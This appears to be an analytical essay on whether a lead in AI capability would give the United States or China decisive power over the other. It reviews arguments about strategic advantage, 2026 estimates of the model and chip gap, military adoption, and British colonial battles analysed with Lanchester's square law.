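# Gaps in AI capability between great powers and what they do to the distribution of power

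## The claim that a lead in AI gives power over other states

A state that leads in an important technology can sometimes impose its will on states that lag behind. Many people who write about artificial intelligence expect the leading state in AI to gain this kind of power, and they mostly have the United States and China in mind. Both are great powers, which here means states strong enough to affect politics far beyond their own regions. Companies in both countries build frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given date, or models close to them. President Donald Trump has put the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this statement as one sign that many Americans believe a race has already begun.

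The strongest version of the claim is that a state can use a technological lead to devastating effect, that the effect grows with the lead, and that AI could open a larger lead than any earlier technology. Much of the argument concerns AI more capable than today's, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, or superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans in almost every field.

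The size of a lead can mean the capability gap, which is the difference in what two actors' technology can do at the same date, or the lead time, which is how long the follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. If progress speeds up while the follower stays six months behind, the lead time stays the same but the capability gap widens, because more progress happens in six months. Much of the case for AI as a source of power depends on this distinction.

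### How much power a lead could give

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) opens by defining this as an actor having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant state may also have to be safe from every later attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could calm other governments' fears about its AI, uses a definition that puts less emphasis on conquest: the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

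An advantage well short of this would still change world politics, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two grades. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, or from new kinds of drones. A "strategic monopoly" on power would also upset the nuclear balance and let the leading state decide its rivals' fate. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The distinction matters because a great deal of evidence could support the claim that AI can give a state subnuclear dominance without bearing on whether it can give a strategic monopoly.

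### Why AI might open a wider lead than earlier technologies

The clearest argument for proportionality is a calculation in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, rated states on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time. He estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. In one of his examples, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, in the sense that something like one new ship could beat all the old ones together. No state ever held such a margin over its contemporaries, because several industrial powers advanced at about the same time and kept one another in check. But if AI makes the future resemble the Industrial Revolution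 at ten to a hundred times the speed, a three-year lead would contain as much progress as 30 to 300 years did in that era.

The argument depends on how much AI speeds up technological progress. At a hundred times the old pace, building a thirty-year lead takes less than four months. At ten times, it takes three years, which is a long time to keep rivals out. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project becomes able to gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more. He calls his case an argument by analogy and says he is no historian. His ratings are guesses, mostly about hypothetical battles.

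Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the claim its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians who invent day and night. Applied to military research, he argues, they would make a century of progress in less than ten years, going from horses and rifles to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. He cites the one-sided Gulf War of 1991 to show the effect of a 20- to 30-year technological lead in battle, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. At ten years of military progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq, but a lead of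 one year would give only a third to a half of it.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI systems. A few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone. He thinks the leader could also gain an industrial advantage, because once robots automate physical labour, its economy might grow by tens of percent a year and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects the resulting advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

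The idea of a century of progress in a decade has a more careful defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a growth model from economics in which the rate of technological progress is

α · S^λ / A^β

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology so far, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by about 68 percent instead of 100, because researchers duplicate one another's work. They set β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, about its average over the past century, the model settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent progress a year. To run at ten times that pace for a decade, research effort must rise about 600-fold, which is roughly a doubling every year. In the scenario they label conservative,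 AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it draws level with human effort. That multiplies it by ten million and yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

The obvious difficulty is that physical work, such as drug trials and pilot plants, does not run faster because more minds are thinking about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that simulations can replace some experiments, abundant thinking would make the remaining ones far better designed, and fast fields can keep the average up while slow ones stall. In a footnote, though, they try a more pessimistic formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-millionfold increase then gives about thirteen times the normal pace, even assuming that ideas never get harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". So the result depends on how returns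 behave at quantities of research that nobody has ever observed. It also describes technology in general, and weapons, which somebody has to build and test, could advance much more slowly than the average even if mathematics and software advance quickly.

### Five premises

A better AI model does not by itself give a state power over a rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument of what it calls the "dominance doctrine" into three steps: automated AI research makes the lead insurmountable, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader can use that advantage to neutralise its opponents. These steps can be divided further into five premises, each of which can be tested in its own way.

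1. One state gets ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives reasons to expect this of the United States, whose small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. The evidence lies in comparisons of models and of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems.
2. The lead lasts long enough to use. The leader need not invent more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model every project can draw on all public discoveries plus whatever it has kept to itself, so the project with the largest private stock stays in front. The premise fails if diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who did not invent it, is fast. Spies and leaks speed it up, and so do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
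3. The lead converts into military or economic strength. Designs have to become weapons in the hands of trained units, or products and processes in firms.
4. That strength overcomes the rival's defences, nuclear weapons included.
5. The leader chooses to use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* has a word, "trampling", for what other governments fear, which is that the leader would use its advantage to undermine their country's very survival. Use can also be quieter than that. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, would have the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clear.

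The full argument is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and a very fast intelligence explosion, for instance, would make several of the premises more likely at once. Lesser conclusions need fewer premises. Subnuclear dominance does not require a way to overcome nuclear weapons, and Forethought explores a route on which one country outgrows the others without attacking anybody.

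Aschenbrenner's own essay gives the strongest reasons to doubt the premise that the lead lasts. He argues that China can make adequate chips and build power plants faster than the United States, and that it could steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, whose security he thinks is very poor. He therefore expects the United States to lose the lead he considers decisive unless it changes course.

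### Why a gap in models is not yet a gap in power

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that "advantage is necessarily relative." A state that makes its forces ten times better gains nothing over a rival that does the same, and a technology that could have let a state conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military capability and undermined the rival's nuclear deterrent. If improvement were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view of speed in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on a chapter of Bostrom's book. He thought very fast change could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of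 the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was slower.

On the threshold view, power jumps at a certain point instead of rising steadily with the size of a lead. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, because a state either has them or does not. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats them as an exception among technologies for that reason, and allows that AI might become another if it began to improve itself very quickly. A six-month lead would bring some money and prestige in ordinary times, but the same lead during an intelligence explosion might give a state decisive power. Kokotajlo's arithmetic is compatible with this view, since in his account too a short lead is valuable when progress is fast.

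The power a lead gives also depends on what the leader is ahead in. A gap in models shows up in tests of what AI systems can do, while a gap in weapons also depends on factories and procurement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's wealth will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on the quality of its models, because the number of chips determines how many AI workers it can run. Countries can also differ in how well their armies, ministries and firms reorganise their work around the new tools. A country may lead in one of these areas and trail in another. Katzke and Futerman note that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by leading in its development.

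A technological lead of a given size also does not always produce the same degree of obedience. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few dozen or few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The case is weak evidence about great powers because outsiders have almost nothing to gain there, as the essay acknowledges. But it does show that a stronger party's power depends on how much loss of life and moral wrong it will accept, as well as on its technology.

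### The sceptics

Some writers doubt that a lead in AI would give a state power over others. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen cites Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology. Wang says that learning the term "decisive strategic advantage" helped him understand Silicon Valley's ideas about AI, but he does not believe in such an advantage. He says that China is behind, but not by years, and that its laboratories would probably follow an American superintelligence closely. He adds that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen notes that coming first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues list further reasons for doubt: brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and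 production, espionage may make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

Wang makes one exception, for an advantage that is "decisive immediately", and his real disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how quickly a lead becomes decisive. A follower only months behind has time to catch up if the leader needs several years to turn better models into better armies, but not if the leader needs only months.

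### Why Britain is the usual parallel

Nobody can observe a superintelligent state, so both sides argue from history, above all that of the British Empire. Britain industrialised first, and Forethought estimates that its share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small* presents the argument that the revolution was so large because Britain combined technological advances with military power, which gave it easy access to markets from the Americas to the Far East. A small country with better machines came to rule much larger populations, which is roughly what the claim about AI predicts. But Britain later lost its lead, which seemed unassailable in 1851 and was under threat by 1870, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*. The United States had comfortably passed it in industry before the end of the century.

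British history is much better evidence about what a leading state can do to countries far behind it than about what it can do to its nearest rival, which limits what the parallel can show about the United States and China. Overcoming Bias points out that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on everyone else. Kokotajlo writes that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America by force if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

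## How large the AI gap between the United States and China is

At the end of 2026 the United States leads China by roughly half a year in AI models and by several years in making the chips that run them. China leads in electricity. It is much less clear which country is ahead in using AI, in the economy or in the armed forces, because few figures compare the two directly.

### Frontier models

The most direct estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14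 months. These figures run to December 2025.

Most estimates from 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months for skill in cyberattacks. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

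AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, at levels from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models try to break into a simulated company network on their own, an attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker American model seven months its senior, so its lag on this test was probably longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

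AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025, which suggests that the followers were catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has widened again.

The US government's test centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability, a lag of six months (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It rates the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, a lag of four months. This cyber result agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks.

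### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because people calculate the lag in different ways. Companies release models every few months, so the follower's score almost never matches one of the leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: count back to the leader's model that scored just above the follower's, count back to the one that scored just below, or fit smooth lines through the scores.

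The choice of method makes a large difference to the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has 151.6 ECI points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5, and GPT-5 had fallen just short of it more than eight months earlier. The lag is therefore five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if measured from GPT-5. For the smooth line, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, also from April, was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, which is a lag of between six and seven months at that pace.

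The same conversion turns Epoch's average gap of 8 points into almost seven months, although Epoch itself counts four. Counting back to the first better model tends to give a short lag, because a new model usually scores well above the old level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched an American model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already scored 60. Seven months is probably a better estimate of the American lead than four, but it is still rough, because Epoch's uncertainty ranges overlap, at 148 to 159 points for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

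The choice of benchmark matters even more. In early October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind their American rivals. He used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared the countries on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. The best public American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28 percent less. New American releases explain some of the difference between the two estimates, and Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method.

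CAISI's results show the same problem within a single report. On a public set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent, against 100 for GPT-5.5 and 97.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 60.7 for Opus 4.8. The mathematics problems may be too easy to separate the models, developers may tune their models to public tests, or the answers may end up in the training data. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked.

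*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to protect their data, and those companies may serve a degraded version of the model. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

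### Why this is not quite the gap between the countries

Companies in both countries make open and closed models. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, while Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. The gap between open and closed models is still a useful stand-in for the gap between the countries, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But if a Chinese company had a closed model better than any open one, the open-weight lag would overstate China's lag.

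There may also be models that outsiders have never tested. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China operates models that are not public, so the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". American companies also restrict access to some of their strongest systems. Release dates further distort the comparison, because a company that holds back a finished model for three months looks three months slower than it is.

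Evidence from late 2026 suggests the lag is, if anything, growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and copy American models. In a December essay, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, even though commentators keep describing China as catching up. I think four to nine months is a reasonable range, and about seven is the best single guess.

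### From months of lag to a ratio

A lag in months converts into a ratio of capabilities if capability doubles at a steady rate. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and the follower stands where the leader stood L months ago. The leader has doubled its capability L/D times since then, so the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

2^(L/D)

This formula works well for the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research group METR tracks this length and calls it the "time horizon". The ratios are as follows.

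| Lag | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 14 months | 11.3 | 4.0 |

If the lag stays at seven months while the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 percent on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40 percent on METR's measure in October 2024.

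The ratio of 3.4 does not show how much more powerful the United States is than China, partly because it depends on how capability is measured. On the ECI, the same seven-month gap is about 8 points, or 5 percent of the leader's score, and that percentage does not measure relative power either.

The value of handling longer tasks also depends on the job. Suppose American systems can manage 24-hour tasks and Chinese systems can manage seven-hour tasks. The American systems could then carry out an attack like the one in AISI's simulated network, which takes an expert about 20 hours, while the Chinese systems probably could not. Both could do a two-hour job, such as summarising a batch of intelligence reports, so the lead would matter very little there. The ratio also describes a single AI system, but a country's strength depends as well on how many systems it can run and what it can do with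 their output.

### Chips, electricity and the economy

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Adam Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. GPUs are the processors that train and run most AI models. This five-to-one ratio is a year and a half old, so it is only a rough guide to the current gap. American experts cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* estimate that China is several years behind in making advanced chips.

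This advantage has not produced an equally large lead in models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, and they came out less than six months apart. A follower can evidently get close with far less computing power, partly because methods improve and partly because it can learn from the leader's work.

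China's cheaper models offset some of the American advantage in how much AI work each country can do. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress, but on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 could solve every time, it cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Prices are an imperfect guide to the computing power a model needs.

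China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States. This would matter most if electricity became the main limit on new data centres. As long as China is short of advanced chips, it cannot make full use of this advantage in AI.

The evidence does not show a clear leader in deploying AI in the economy. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, against 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. A country can therefore build the best models and be slow to use them, but the article gives no figure for China, so the ranking does not show that China is faster. The Business Times reports that cheap Chinese models are closing the gap in user numbers, though Chinese AI companies may not make a profit until 2030.

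### Military use

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of three to six months in models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, tells the site that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. That takes clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. Many military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

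If this is right, small differences in how fast armies adopt AI can outweigh the gap in models. Suppose the American forces took five years to put a new capability into service and the Chinese forces took four. China would field it first despite getting the model seven months later. These adoption times are hypothetical, but a one-year difference is plausible in programmes that last several years.

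The argument is weakest for cyberattacks, which don't require new vehicles or retrained infantry. Hindustan Times, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the US National Security Agency is already testing Anthropic's Mythos model for defending American military networks and finding weaknesses in foreign ones. A few months' lead could matter there, at least until the other side fixes its software. AI might also speed up adoption, in which case earlier military technologies would be a poor guide.

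It is hard to say whether the American or Chinese military is ahead in using AI. American forces have used it in war. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude supported operations in Iran. The Cipher Brief says China is building drone swarms into its military doctrine and involving civilian AI companies directly in modernising its forces. These examples don't show how well the systems work or how many units have them.

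Overall military power is easier to compare, and the balance has moved towards China. The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, rates 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators in its annual Asia Power Index. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Michelle Ng, 2026), published in *The Straits Times* on 4 December, reported that the United States scored 78.9 out of 100 in the latest edition, 5.3 points ahead of China. That lead was down from 6.7 points a year earlier and was the smallest since the index began in 2018.

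Those scores measure overall power, including diplomacy, trade and culture. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the institute as saying that the American lead in military capability alone is also the narrowest on record. *亞洲實力指數2026* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reports that the United States still spends nearly three times as much as China on its armed forces and leads in air power, aircraft carriers and nuclear missile submarines. China leads in land-based missiles and ground forces, and it can now deploy forces in the Pacific faster and on a larger scale.

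AI does not seem to explain much of this shift. American companies had the better models throughout, and Lowy's researchers attribute the narrower gap in overall power more to American missteps than to Chinese advances. The war with Iran used up American missiles and drew forces away from Asia. In CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026), Jack Sato, one of the researchers, also points to China's rapid military build-up and thinks the American setbacks may be reversible.

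## How better weapons made Britain's colonial battles one-sided

Britain's nineteenth-century colonial wars include some of the most extreme cases of a technological lead becoming military strength. British forces repeatedly beat larger armies, and sometimes killed dozens or hundreds of enemies for each soldier they lost. But the results varied greatly between battles fought with nearly the same weapons.

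### Reaching, conquering and holding territory

*The Tools of Empire*, by the historian Daniel Headrick (1981), is the best-known account of how industrial technology extended European empires. It covers, in turn, the steamboats and quinine that got Europeans into a territory, the guns they used to conquer it, and the communications that helped them hold it.

Sailing ships had great trouble going up rivers against the current, but steamers could do it in almost any weather, carry heavy guns and tow other ships. In Africa, though, access to the rivers was of little use while malaria killed the crews. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of Headrick's 1979 article, disease often killed more than half the Europeans on expeditions into the interior early in the nineteenth century. Quinine, a drug that works against malaria, made these expeditions much safer. In 1854 the steamer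 Pleiad went up the Niger with a European crew who took quinine every day, and all of them came back.

The guns improved in two stages. In the 1830s British soldiers still carried a musket much like the one used at the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, which was accurate to about 100 metres and fired two or three shots a minute. In the first stage, percussion caps made muskets more reliable, and rifled barrels, which spin the bullet, gave them a much longer range. In the second, soldiers began to load from the breech, at the back of the barrel, so they could reload quickly and while lying down. A good breech-loader fired about ten shots a minute, and the Maxim machine gun of the 1880s fired about 500.

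Steamships, railways and the telegraph let a small garrison hold a large territory, because troops could move quickly to wherever a revolt broke out. A steam-powered force from Hong Kong helped to crush the Indian Rebellion of 1857, according to *Britain's Steam Empire* (2023), an essay on the history of technology. The textbook *Traditions and Encounters*, by Bentley, says ocean steamships cut the journey from Britain to India "from years to weeks", though that fits an exchange of letters better than a single voyage. By 1900 the telegraph reached most of the world, and railways carried soldiers inland and goods to the ports.

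Most of these inventions had civilian uses first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites Headrick's steamships and quinine as examples of how general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The comparison with AI is reasonable, since AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and changes most sectors of an economy. But these tools do not explain the whole empire, because Britain had conquered most of India before it had any of them. In a later book, *Power over Peoples*, Headrick stresses that superior technology never guaranteed success. A review in the history journal Connections quotes his view that steam, medicine and weapons were "necessary but not sufficient".

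### The First Opium War

British merchants paid for Chinese tea partly by selling Indian opium, which the Chinese government had banned. In 1839 the official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed their opium at Canton. Britain responded with a fleet and eventually sent at least 19,000 troops and 37 ships. China had about 222,000 troops, but only a fraction of them fought the British.

The war was between a sea power and a land power. *The Steamboat*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that British planners did not believe they could win a long land war in China, because they had learned from the American Revolution how hard it was for an army to occupy a vast country. Steamboats let them take warships up the rivers instead.

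The most famous of these steamers was the Nemesis, an iron paddle ship 56 metres long. John Laird's yard at Birkenhead launched her in 1839 for the Secret Committee of the East India Company. She carried two 32-pounder guns, four 6-pounders and a rocket launcher. The Victorian Web describes her as flat-bottomed and not particularly seaworthy, but perfectly suited to gunboat diplomacy. Her draught of 1.8 metres mattered most, because it let her go where large warships would have run aground.

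In February 1841 a British force of 12 ships and about 1,000 men captured the forts that guarded the river below Canton. The British had five men wounded, while the Chinese had at least 500 killed or wounded and lost more than 500 guns. In March the Nemesis and five other vessels went up a side channel that the Chinese had thought too shallow and winding for foreigners. In three days they destroyed nine war junks and captured six forts, with only three men wounded.

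These victories did not make the Chinese government give in. According to *Britain's Steam Empire*, it gave in because of an advance in 1842, when the Nemesis and other steamers towed warships 150 miles up the Yangtze to its junction with the Grand Canal. The canal carried grain from the south to Beijing, and the British could now block it.

Over the whole war, the British had 87 men killed in action and the Chinese an estimated 3,100. Britain's exchange ratio (enemy losses divided by its own) was therefore about 36 to one in deaths. The ratio excludes disease, which killed far more British and Indian soldiers than Chinese forces did.

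The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong Island, the right to trade at five ports and 21 million silver dollars, six million of them as compensation for the opium that Lin had destroyed. It also ended the monopoly of the Chinese merchants who had controlled foreign trade at Canton. The treaty did not legalise the opium trade, but Saylor Academy's *The First Opium War* describes how the drug became a regular item of trade despite the imperial ban. Other "unequal treaties" followed, and most lasted until the Second World War.

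Better infantry weapons explain only part of this result, since many British soldiers still carried muskets and most of the fleet's heavy guns were on sailing ships. Steam did more to determine where Britain could use its firepower. It let the navy go beyond raiding the coast and threaten the capital's food supply, which was enough to win large concessions from a country Britain had no hope of occupying.

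### Omdurman

By the end of the century the difference in weapons was much larger. In the 1880s the Mahdists, a religious movement, drove the Egyptian government and its British allies out of Sudan. A British force set out in 1884 to rescue General Charles Gordon, who was besieged in Khartoum. At Abu Klea it beat a larger army, losing 74 men and killing about 1,100. But it travelled slowly, by river and camel, and its first steamers reached Khartoum two days after the city fell and Gordon died.

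Before the main battle, General Herbert Kitchener solved the problem of distance by having his engineers build a railway across the Nubian desert. The line bypassed a long bend of the Nile and carried gunboats in sections, along with supplies, past the rapids. Alongside the gunboats, he used a steamer requisitioned from the tourism company Cook & Son.

On 2 September 1898 Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers at Omdurman, across the river from Khartoum. Between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked them over open ground. Kitchener's artillery opened fire from more than two kilometres away, and his troops fired rifles and Maxim guns as the attackers came closer. Most of the Mahdists had spears, swords or old rifles, and few got near enough to use them.

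By the end of the day about 12,000 Mahdists were dead, 13,000 wounded and 5,000 captured. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 382 wounded. About 250 Mahdists died for each death in Kitchener's army, and the ratio was 58 to one including the wounded. *Imperialism and War Technology* notes that the slaughter troubled even imperialists such as Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle.

### Lanchester's square law

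A simple model shows why a large edge in weapons can produce results like this and a smaller edge may not even bring victory. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published it during the First World War. Suppose armies of A and B soldiers fight each other. Each soldier in the first army puts a enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the second puts b out of action. The armies then shrink at these rates:

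dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

As the battle goes on, aA² and bB² both fall at the rate 2abAB, so the difference between them, aA² − bB², stays constant. If it is positive at the start, the second army reaches zero first and the first army wins. An army's strength thus grows in proportion to its effectiveness but with the square of its numbers, because doubling an army doubles its fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

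If the first army wins, its survivors number

√(A₀² − (b/a)B₀²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. The table gives the results for 10,000 soldiers against 20,000, with a rising edge in effectiveness for the smaller army.

| Edge of the smaller army (a/b) | Winner | Losses of the smaller army | Losses of the larger army | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger army | 10,000 | 2,700 | 0.3 |
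| 3 | Larger army | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 4 | Neither | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 10 | Smaller army | 2,250 | 20,000 | 9 |
| 100 | Smaller army | 200 | 20,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 | Smaller army | 20 | 20,000 | 999 |

At an edge of exactly four, the two sides wear each other down to nothing. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) derives this case and shows that both armies shrink by the same percentage every hour. Below four, better weapons raise the enemy's losses but do not bring victory. Near four, a small improvement can change which side wins. With an edge of 3.9 the smaller army is wiped out, while with 4.1 it wins and has about 1,560 soldiers left.

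An army outnumbered n to one needs an edge of more than n² to win. Well above that threshold, its exchange ratio grows roughly in proportion to the edge and is close to 2/n times the edge. The claim that power grows with the size of a lead therefore holds in this model only once the lead is large enough to overcome the enemy's numbers.

The winner's benefit does not grow in proportion to the exchange ratio. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold edge saves about 2,050 of its soldiers, but going on to a thousandfold edge saves only 180 more. The review in Connections similarly concludes from Headrick's history that technological superiority brings diminishing returns.

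The edge also depends on the length of the lead and the speed of progress. Suppose weapons became twice as effective every ten years. The smaller army would need a lead of 20 years to break even, 33 years for a tenfold edge and 66 for a hundredfold one. If progress ran ten times as fast, the army would still need the same advantage in weapons to break even, but a two-year lead would provide it.

### Where real battles depart from the model

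Lanchester's law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle, picks a new target as soon as the last one falls, and stays equally effective. It also assumes that nobody retreats, surrenders, takes cover or receives reinforcements. Because it treats each soldier as firing at one enemy at a time, it describes machine guns and artillery poorly.

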